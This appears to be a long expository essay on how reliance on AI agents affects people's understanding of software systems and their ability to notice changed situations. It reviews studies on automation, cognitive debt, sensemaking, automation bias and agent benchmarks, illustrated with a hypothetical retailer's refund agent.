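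A short briefing would put the engineer right, but it would do little for the employee who is out of practice.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can weaken the abilities operators need when it fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft.

Her argument begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

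An operator who has spent years watching screens may no longer be an expert at running the plant by hand. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, and that requires more skill than an ordinary day's work. The retailer's staff are in a similar position if they decide only the cases that the agent passes on, since those are the difficult ones.

Their knowledge of the system suffers too, because people build such knowledge by using the system and seeing the results. Bainbridge pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant could often draw on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would lack. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports a similar finding by Beane (2019) in robotic surgery. The expert surgeon controlled the procedure from a console and needed less help from trainees, so the approved ways of learning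 surgery stopped working.

Awareness takes time to build as well. Plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have those minutes. (This matters less for refunds, most of which can wait an hour.)

Operators cannot make up for this by watching more carefully. Even motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if designers automated a decision because a machine makes it better than a person, operators have to check decisions they could not have made as well themselves.

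Drawing on earlier research and industrial experience, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper does not measure how quickly operators lose their understanding, or whether the same happens to people who supervise software that works in ordinary language.

### Cognitive debt in a team

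Bainbridge wrote mostly about individual operators, while Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for a whole team's loss of shared understanding. Developers who write code themselves, even bad code, have to think it through, so they gain at least a partial understanding of it. They can accept code from an AI system without that effort. If a whole team does this for months, it keeps adding code without learning how that code works.

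Storey distinguishes this from handing over a well-defined task, such as spell-checking. She is concerned about what Shaw and Nave (2026) call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's output with hardly any scrutiny. Shaw and Nave found that it raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. A team may therefore believe it understands its system better than it does.

She lists several warning signs. At the retailer, they might look like this:

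- Engineers avoid changing the code that checks refund limits because they are afraid of breaking something.
- Someone changes the wording of an email, and the agent starts refusing gift cards.
- New employees take months to settle in. The manual tells them what the agent does but not why, and their colleagues don't know either.
- People lose track of who knows what, and ask an AI system instead of each other.
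- Only one engineer understands the link to the payment service, and everyone worries about what will happen if she leaves.

Any of these could have another cause. Engineers may avoid a piece of code because it is badly written, and newcomers will settle in slowly at a company that never trained them properly, whether or not it uses AI.

In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI had already answered those questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and architecture. Seniors may therefore still be passing on the reasons behind the system, but they have fewer chances to notice what a newcomer has misunderstood. Most participants also said that learning through AI tended to be shallower.

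*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 written sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners. These sources describe developers who cannot explain code they have merged, and gaps in understanding that go unnoticed until somebody needs the knowledge. According to one, a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system.

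These accounts are useful for showing what to look for, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. People who write articles about AI tend to have strong opinions, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. The accounts are not fully independent either, since the number of articles peaked in the month after Storey published a widely read post on the subject. (She is also one of the review's authors.)

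Researchers do not yet agree on what "cognitive debt" means. Kosmyna and colleagues, for example, used the term in a 2025 study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Their results concern individuals' mental engagement, so they cannot show whether a team still understands its software.

### Errors in familiar and unfamiliar code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this more directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Nobody had told them that their understanding would be tested. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the first two programs and five in the third, for example by turning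 a plus into a minus, and asked the participants to find them without any tools.

| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

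On average, participants worked 20% faster in their own code than in generated code and found 11% more of the errors. The researchers did not report a significance test for either difference, but they did test the time per error found, which combines the two. It was 21.7% lower for self-written code, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.043, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in 100). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true effect could be negligible or considerable.

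The difference between generated and unseen code was larger and much more certain (*p* < 0.001). People who wrote prompts and fitted the results together learned something about the program, though less than if they had written it themselves.

The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they took only half a minute longer to search for errors. They could have spent part of the ten minutes studying the generated code, but the screen recordings show no obvious increase in checking. One participant described his approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The researchers planted errors only after every program had passed their tests, so working code did not prove that the participant understood it.

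The experiment was limited to very short programs and a small language model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off. A stronger model might widen the gap because people would have less to correct, or narrow it by producing code closer to what they expected. The test also partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. People would presumably remember less of either after a year.

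### Agents compared with chatbots

People who use a chatbot usually have to fit its code into their own program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits the program directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students used the agent, while others used a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

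The students then answered questions about their own programs, such as what a piece of code was for and what would happen if it changed. Those who had used the agent had completed more of the original task in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap conventionally considered large (*p* < 0.002). The gap remained even though the agent had shown them each change for review and summarised what it had done.

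In the last part, everyone had 20 minutes to add new features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did not do much better than the others. Balepur and colleagues think their weaker understanding cancelled out most of this advantage.

With the agent, beginners produced code as accurate as more knowledgeable students did, but understood it less. A manager who looked only at the finished websites could not have told the two groups apart. Most students preferred the agent, though they said they understood its code less well.

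The students had little reason to care about a website they would never use again, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models of late 2026. Both groups also used AI, so the experiment compares two ways of using it and does not show what the students would have learned without it.

### Learning a new library

A developer who doesn't understand a particular program may still have the skill to work it out. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined whether people acquire this skill when they work with AI. The participants were 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

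The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The difference in scores was statistically significant (*p* = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest for questions about debugging, perhaps because the developers without AI had more practice at it. The median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

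Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
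| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how they worked. People who like to understand things may ask more questions and also remember more, so the questions may not have caused the better scores.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand over a whole task, but he disputes the conclusions drawn from this. About half of the AI users retyped the generated code by hand, which took time without improving their scores. He calculates that the AI users were 25% faster when these retypers are excluded. He also notes that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model at the time.

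His most interesting objection is that someone who learns 75% as much from each task learns just as much overall after completing a third more tasks. That may hold for broad familiarity with a system, but it is less convincing for debugging, where knowing three-quarters of what you need about four parts of a system may be less useful than knowing three parts thoroughly. An experiment that lasts about an hour cannot settle the question.

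### Colonoscopies without AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of a skill that people already had, whereas Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning something new. They compared how often doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can develop into cancer, in procedures done without AI before and after the doctors' clinics introduced AI assistance. Yao reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which means doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer people per 1,000 patients.

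Bainbridge's argument predicts a result like this, but the study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain it. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have tended to use AI for the patients they considered most at risk, which would have left fewer adenomas to find in the rest. A comparison with similar clinics that did not introduce AI over the same months would help rule out general trends, and randomly choosing which procedures used AI would prevent doctors' choice of patients from affecting the result.

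The finding still deserves attention because it comes from real medical work, while most experiments on understanding use exercises that participants will never need again.

### Studies that found no loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. They scored 7.86 out of 15 for understanding the code without Copilot and 7.27 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59).

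There may have been no loss, but this result doesn't establish that. Individual scores varied by about three points, so with only 15 people, a real loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. If that familiarity raised their scores, it could have hidden a loss.

Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, tested 21 people and likewise found no major overall difference in comprehension with and without AI. But participants who let the AI steer their work performed well only while they had it, and they struggled to explain what they had done or apply it to a new task.

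There is also some evidence that people learn from AI at work. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) of call-centre staff who used an AI assistant. When the assistant was out of service, the staff still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. They may have learned good answers from its suggestions, but handling chats quickly is a narrower ability than diagnosing why a system has gone wrong.

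In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or poorly. The researchers took this as a sign that AI had helped some juniors learn but had taken the place of learning for others.

### Nobody understood the whole system before

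Storey's concern is whether a team has enough shared understanding of a system to change it safely. She agrees with the objection that no one has ever understood the whole of a large system, and that developers have always used libraries they never read and copied solutions from websites. She cites research from 1988 which found that knowledge of a software system is spread over many people.

Suppose eight engineers look after 40 parts of the retailer's software. Each understands ten parts, divided so that two people understand each one. Then an agent writes 20 more parts that nobody studies. Each engineer still understands ten, but nobody understands a third of the system. It has always been normal for each person to know only part of a system, but that doesn't make it safe to have parts that nobody understands.

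The objection does show that organisations should not demand complete understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues treat incomplete understanding as a problem only when the team understands less than its work requires. An engineer who writes a one-off report may need to know very little about how the code works, but someone has to know the payment code well.

Other critics blame poor engineering. Michael Würsch and others replied to Storey that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation should prevent the loss of knowledge. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI changes the incentives by making code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to slow themselves down deliberately. If she is right, a team that keeps up with its own code could lose track of it by producing it faster. None of the experiments described here varied how fast a team produced code.

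### AI as a teacher

AI systems can also explain unfamiliar work to the person doing it. An engineer who inherits a program can ask what each part does and get an answer in seconds, when she might once have waited a day for a colleague. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, ten described discussing their approach with an AI system and comparing it with alternatives the system offered. They said this improved their reasoning and understanding, but the survey did not test this.

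People with a task to finish may not use AI this way. Ten of the 15 participants in Qiao and colleagues' experiment said Copilot had not helped them understand the application, and several said they had used it to produce code. After writing some code, the participants who understood more went back to look at the code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. This is a correlation, and better programmers may simply check more often.

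A randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Yao summarises, gives stronger evidence that the design of the tool matters. School pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% better marks in practice but 17% worse marks in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints also improved practice marks, without lowering exam marks. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, differences between the pupils are unlikely to explain these results.

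Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce, in which people solve more problems at the first attempt and make fewer quick corrections. Among most users, those who showed this pattern more strongly after the release of ChatGPT improved slightly more slowly, and the difference was about 6% of the average rating gain. The association was not significant among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that this elite group used AI to support their practice, while many others used it instead of practising. But people can also solve more problems at the first attempt because they have become better at programming, which makes the pattern hard to interpret.

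An AI system can describe what code does more reliably than why somebody wanted it. If nobody at the retailer recorded the reason for the 30-euro limit, a model may invent a plausible one, such as preventing fraud. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review considers a confidently invented reason worse than an answer that the reason is unknown. Storey warns that a team that has AI write all its explanations may only appear to understand the code, which makes the loss of understanding harder to detect.

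### Teams over several years

The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who have AI write a program tend to know less about it shortly afterwards, and that those who hand over a kind of task that is new to them tend to learn less from it. The size of the loss seems to depend on the tool and on whether the user keeps thinking about the problem.

None of these studies measured what happens to a team's shared understanding over several years. Most tested individuals within a couple of hours of the work. Yao's records cover years, but they concern individual contestants rather than teams. Tavantzis and colleagues call for measures of both individual and team understanding, and for research on how cognitive debt builds up over time.

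The evidence is also mostly about people who write software. The retailer's refund staff supervise an agent whose code they may never have seen. No experiment here tested whether such people maintain an accurate understanding of what their agent is currently doing, or how quickly they could regain it after losing it.

A study of the retailer's team could ask its members every six months to predict what the agent will do with 20 unusual requests, explain the reasons for five rules and decide ten disputed claims by themselves. It would have to do the same with comparable teams that do not use an agent, account for people joining and leaving, and keep individual results from managers. Tavantzis and colleagues warn that people who expect an employer to judge them on such scores may hide what they do not understand.

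## How people recognise that the situation has changed

An engineer who knows exactly how the refund agent works can predict what it will do with a claim for a missing parcel, but she may not know that the carrier's drivers went on strike this morning. To see that the agent's decision has become wrong, she needs to learn about the strike and have a reason to connect it with the agent's work. People who deal with customers, suppliers and unusual cases every day pick up many facts like this, most of which are never logged.

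### What people near the work know

The refund log contains the customer's message, the agent's lookups, the approval and the payment. A clerk who has handled exceptions at the retailer for some years might also know:

- history: when the kettle supplier last changed factories, the lids leaked for two months
- reasons: the agent holds furniture refunds for two days because the warehouse used to mislay the paperwork
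- informal news: a friend who drives for the carrier expects a strike vote on Friday
- what customers are angry about: this week's callers are fed up with hearing that they should ask their neighbours
- what a number ought to look like today: 40 claims for missing parcels is normal on most Tuesdays, but not on the Tuesday after a public holiday, when the carrier delivered nothing the day before

The log records the 40 claims but not that about ten were expected today, so a dashboard that compares 40 with the usual average will show nothing odd.

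Nurses have similar knowledge. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) mentions a patient who turns paler while needing slightly more oxygen, blood pressure that recovers more slowly after a nurse turns the patient over, and small changes in mental state. Routine measurements may not capture any of these.

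### Frames and violated expectations

The psychologist Gary Klein studies how experienced people, such as fire commanders and nurses, work out what is going on. *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is an explanation, such as a story or a map, that a person uses to judge which facts matter and what to expect next. People usually build a frame from one or two early facts, which the researchers call anchors, so what someone notices first strongly influences what she looks for afterwards.

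Usually the frame fits, and the person only fills in details. When something violates an expectation, she can explain it away, or she can question the frame, compare the frame with a rival explanation or replace it. If she has no frame that fits, she has to look for one. These activities have no fixed order.

Suppose a clerk on the retailer's exceptions team opens a claim for a parcel that the carrier's tracking page shows as delivered but that never arrived. Her frame for such claims is that a neighbour has taken the parcel in, so she asks the customer to check next door and expects it to turn up within a day.

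By eleven o'clock she has five of these claims, all from the same town, when a normal morning brings one. She could keep her frame by supposing that a new driver is repeatedly delivering to the wrong door. Sieck and colleagues call such an argument a knowledge shield, because it protects the frame from the new fact. The explanation may be true, but she also considers that a thief may be following the delivery van.

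Then a colleague tells her that his sister, who lives in that town, can't get her parcels because the drivers have been on strike since Monday. Yet the tracking page shows deliveries there on Monday evening. She opens the five records and finds that the carrier marked all of them as delivered between 18:02 and 18:04. No driver could have delivered them that quickly, so a neighbour or a thief can't have taken them after delivery. Probably somebody at the depot cleared the day's list in one go and the parcels are still in the building.

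The new frame changes how she interprets old facts. She goes back to two claims from that town which the agent refused on Monday night because it had read "delivered", and she now thinks both customers were telling the truth. She also expects more claims from the town until the strike ends, and none from towns where the drivers are working. She can test the idea by calling the depot.

The retailer's database already held every delivery time. What it lacked was the strike, which gave her a reason to look at them.

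### What experienced people ask

Sieck and colleagues tested whether experience helps people question an anomaly. They gave 60 people a true story from Kosovo. Twenty were members of the public, and 40 were from a US Army command that specialises in information operations, such as campaigns to influence local opinion. Of these 40, 17 had worked in the field. In the story, American troops escort buses that take Serb students to college. To save money, they replace the armoured escort vehicles with aerial surveillance and a guard on the bus. Passenger numbers fall from 60–80 a day to 10.

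Most participants (73%) recognised the fall as the main problem, and field experience made no difference to this. Few asked why the students had stopped riding, but people with field experience did so more often (5 of 17, compared with 3 of the other 43; *p* = 0.02). The numbers were the same for a second useful question, whether somebody else was deciding for the students. Their mothers were keeping them at home, but only three participants thought of the families.

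The groups are small, but the result distinguishes noticing that something is wrong from asking why, two abilities that are easy to confuse. Most people who read the story could see that a number was wrong, but few asked the plain question that would have led to the reason, and most of the experienced readers didn't ask it either. Elsewhere in the project, experts spent no more time than novices questioning their frames, and people with more experience tended to be more confident. The experts' advantage was in the questions they asked after something surprised them.

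### Engineers in three software incidents

In March 2017 about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare software failures. They called their group SNAFUcatchers, and their paper *Winter storm STELLA* covers three incidents. In each, engineers who knew their system well saw it do something they had not known it could do.

At one company, a group of servers was extremely slow to start, and even simple commands took minutes. The main server and the internal network both looked healthy. The engineers switched to a backup server, which seemed to solve the problem until the backup slowed down too. They were already preparing for a major outage when they found that a program further down the line, which processed log messages, was accepting hardly any, so messages had backed up as far as the main server. The backlog would normally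 have done little harm, but for auditing, the server logged every command the engineers typed, and each command had to wait for its log entry, which slowed the investigation itself. The engineers had not considered a cause outside the servers until late in the response.

In another incident, the service that a company used for building and testing software kept seizing up. The team deleted stale machines and restarted the service, but each time it recovered only briefly. Then they noticed errors in the message system the service depended on, and learned that the outside provider hosting that system had just had a capacity problem in the same data centre. The provider's console showed the message system as healthy, and the provider said nothing was wrong with it. The team moved to a new copy of the message system anyway, and the trouble stopped. The recent capacity problem had given the engineers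 reason to doubt the console, but a check that relied on the console would have missed the fault.

In all three cases, the engineers searched quickly and broadly for anything unusual before they had a theory. They then formed, tested and dropped several explanations in quick succession. They did much of this by typing basic commands and reading raw logs, although they had sophisticated monitoring software. They could tell from alerts that something was wrong, but seldom what it was.

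SNAFUcatchers also distinguish two kinds of surprise, following work by the physician Robert Wears. A situational surprise fits what people already believe about how things work, and better warnings can prevent the next one. A fundamental surprise shows that those beliefs are wrong. A late van would be a situational surprise to the refund clerk. Discovering that "delivered" can mean "still at the depot" is a fundamental one, because every decision about missing parcels assumed that it couldn't.

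The companies chose the incidents themselves, and in each one the engineers prevented or limited an outage. Teams that failed may have searched in the same way, so without comparable failures we can't tell which of the engineers' habits helped.

### Parents who think their child is getting worse

Better figures come from a hospital service in Melbourne, where staff began asking parents "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking each set of vital signs. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 24,000 children and nearly 190,000 answers over 26 months. Fewer than 5% of the parents and other carers said they were worried.

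| | Carer worried | No recorded worry |
|---|---|---|
| Child went to intensive care | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Child needed a ventilator | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Child died during the stay | 0.1% | 0.02% |

In about 19% of cases, parents' worry came before any abnormal vital sign, by a median of more than seven hours. Parents know what is normal for their child, so they can notice a change that a general heart rate threshold would not show.

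Mills and colleagues write that worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign. *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health is hard to beat*, a Monash University press statement about the same study, more cautiously describes the association as equally strong. Neither comparison shows that the parents were right in every case. Staff followed an escalation procedure when a parent was worried, and that may itself have sent some children to intensive care. About 93 of every 100 children with a worried carer did not go to intensive care, so worry is usually a false alarm if judged only by that outcome, though following it up with another look at the child takes little effort. Worry also usually didn't come before the abnormal measurements, so it can only supplement them.

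### Fixation on a first explanation

The ability to fit facts into a frame also keeps people attached to a wrong one. Sieck and colleagues collected 14 accounts of getting lost while driving from people they worked with. A lost driver can "bend the map" by mistaking another church for the one he expected, which makes the next landmark easier to misread. The refund clerk could have done the same by finding a separate, plausible reason for each of her five claims, even though the five reasons together were implausible.

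Giving people a different task may help more than telling them to keep an open mind. Sieck and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who asked people to discover how genes control other genes and started them off with a wrong hypothesis. Participants who kept looking for evidence to support it never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the results that did not fit tended to find it.

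Researchers describe their evidence as mixed on whether experience protects people from fixation. When given a story about an Afghan governor of doubtful loyalty, people with field experience considered an average of 1.41 explanations, compared with 0.78 for trained novices. But when officers worked through long sets of reports from Bosnia, the experts kept track of no more storylines than the novices.

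### Automation bias

A copilot can give the clerk the wrong frame before she has formed her own. If every claim arrives with the proposal "refuse, parcel delivered", she starts from that. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

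In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. The instruments showed everything they needed, and some students also had a highly but not perfectly reliable aid that alerted them to events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly only 59% of the time, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

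Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and other research in 2010. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also concluded that complacency, the related problem of monitoring automation poorly, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The retailer therefore can't rely on an instruction in the manual to make clerks check the copilot's proposals carefully, especially in a busy week like the one after Christmas.

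In an aviation study by Rayo and colleagues, as summarised by Woods, professional pilots could be slow to diagnose a problem, or could misdiagnose it, when an automatic safeguard stayed silent. A false alert could prompt them to do the wrong thing, and one automated system could hide faulty behaviour in another. Some of the cues the pilots had were ambiguous or unreliable, so they were not necessarily complacent.

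### Normalisation of deviance

Fixation and automation bias can develop within minutes. Over several years, people can also lose their sense of what is abnormal, and those closest to the work may be the last to notice.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers had dealt with damage to these seals since 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but when a booster came back with a partly eroded ring, they analysed it, concluded that enough margin remained and accepted that much erosion as normal. When later flights brought more damage, they reasoned the same way. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.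 In her account, they were following NASA's procedures for assessing risk, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but they could not prove their case. The people involved had looked for a link with temperature by comparing only the flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights with undamaged seals, and the pattern was obvious. All four of the coldest earlier launches had damaged seals, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

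People can come to treat a gradual change as normal, just as a monitor that learns from recent traces can. A clerk who saw refunds every day while the agent slowly stopped checking purchases would have got used to the change. But a new employee who compared one trace with the written process in her first week would ask why the purchase check was missing.

But newcomers don't know which oddities matter. In the Bosnia exercise, novices were more likely to dismiss important signals as noise and to take reports at face value. The retailer needs a newcomer to ask the question and a veteran to look into it before offering an explanation.

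In a conversation that O'Reilly published, Woods recalled a rule of thumb from the heyday of NASA's mission control: controllers treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until somebody proved otherwise. Under this rule, anyone who wants to explain a surprise away has to prove their case. Following it takes a great deal of time, which is easier to justify for a crewed spacecraft than for a shop.

### Does recognising change need a human?

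The clerk's reasoning about the strike doesn't require a human. An agent with local news and all the tracking records could search every town in seconds for parcels with suspiciously similar delivery times, while she looked at five parcels from one town. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI may fail when events exceed the assumptions behind it, and that people are better at interpreting context. They also concede that stress, too much information and bias worsen human judgement in a crisis. They discuss infrastructure in general and don't measure how well people or AI perform.

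The agent cannot use what nobody records, such as the remark about the colleague's sister. But software can sometimes detect a person's doubt indirectly. Rossetti and colleagues tested a system called CONCERN, which estimates how worried nurses are from their record-keeping. Worried nurses check a patient more often and write more comments. Every hour, the system gives each patient a green, yellow or red score that the whole team can see. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 wards, and staff on a randomly chosen half saw the score.

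Patients whose teams saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 47%. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. We can't tell from the totals whether staff acted sooner on real trouble or reacted to false warnings.

A later study suggests that nurses' behaviour contains information that the measurements lack. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used a model to predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. Its F score was low in every case, but it was higher with both clinical data and signs of nurses' concern (0.25) than with clinical data alone (0.16) or signs of concern alone (0.19).

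Here the software relays what nurses notice to more people, but does not do the noticing for them. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without nurses' expert judgement. If a hospital cut nursing time because the score was so good, it would be removing the judgement that the score depends on.

### Whether models notice outdated premises

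Several experiments from 2026 test whether AI systems notice a change when the information is available to them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is no longer true. For example, a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day, and months later that he has broken his leg. In this case, the researchers would ask the system whether the user still cycles to work, make a request that wrongly assumes he does, such as planning maintenance for his bike, and make a neutral request for a commuting plan. The best system answered 55.2% correctly across all three kinds of question combined. Systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, and they often accepted the outdated assumption in a request. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

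In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a fact while an agent was working. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the session's location changed after the agent had seen it. In the other, it had to approve an insurance claim for the amount claimed minus the deductible, up to a limit, and the limit changed. The agent could look at the original page again at any time.

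| Task and model | What the final screen added | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 0 of 16 |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | Nothing | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing | 1 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | The current policy | 9 of 10 |

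Left to itself, Opus 5 never noticed the change in one workflow but always noticed it in the other, where it went back to the policy. Even for this one model, then, it would be wrong to say in general that it does or doesn't notice change. The reminder helped very little, while showing the current value almost eliminated the clinic problem. The samples are small, both workplaces are artificial, and Sonnet 5's improvement was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

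In other experiments too, agents noticed useful information but often failed to use it. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, they read in more than 90% of attempts that a certain command returned the full solution, but used it in fewer than 7%. These figures may exaggerate the weakness, because an agent might have ignored a solution that would look like cheating to use. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a failure that concerns about cheating would not explain. A small trained model received a new task and correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in the drawer, as its old task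 had required.

Similarly, most readers of the Kosovo story saw the fall in passengers, but few asked about it. None of these experiments gave people the same tasks as the models, so the results do not show that people would have done better. Many human assistants would also book the clinic without double-checking the location.

Researchers are also trying to make agents check their beliefs routinely. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that keeps two written sets of beliefs, one about the present situation and one about how its surroundings respond to its actions. It clears the first set after each task but keeps the second and revises it as evidence comes in. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) proposes that agents query their surroundings to correct outdated beliefs, and points out that each query takes a step the agent could have used for the task. The refund agent could check the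 carrier's service notices before it refuses a claim, but somebody first has to realise that a strike can make the tracking page wrong.

AI agents can therefore sometimes recognise change too. At present, people still supply the facts that nobody has recorded, and they often decide which recorded facts to re-examine.

### Arranging work so that people notice

If the agent handles every ordinary claim, the clerk may see only one of the five parcels or none, and so miss the pattern. The retailer could have each clerk handle 20 ordinary claims a week from start to finish, seeing the copilot's proposal only after deciding. At five minutes a claim, this would take an hour and 40 minutes a week. SNAFUcatchers cite a finding that experts may need regular contact with the running system to be useful immediately in an emergency, and that some therefore keep doing routine work to the detriment of other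 tasks.

People notice a violated expectation more easily if they stated it beforehand. A clerk might write on Monday that she expects 30 to 50 claims for missing parcels on Tuesday, spread over the whole country. Five claims from one small town would then contradict her prediction, even if the total stayed at 40. The retailer should keep old predictions, because a forecast from last January can reveal a drift that everybody has since got used to.

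Handovers need to include reasons as well as the current state. According to SNAFUcatchers, an expert who joins an incident late usually has to find out what was happening just before it began, how it first showed itself, what the others have investigated and what their attempted repairs did. The clerk's note to the evening shift could be short:

> We have seven claims from one town for parcels shown as delivered. We think the parcels are at the depot because the drivers are on strike. Theft is unlikely, since all the delivery times fall within two minutes of each other. If similar claims come from towns without a strike, we are wrong.

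The last sentence gives the next shift a way to escape the frame they have inherited.

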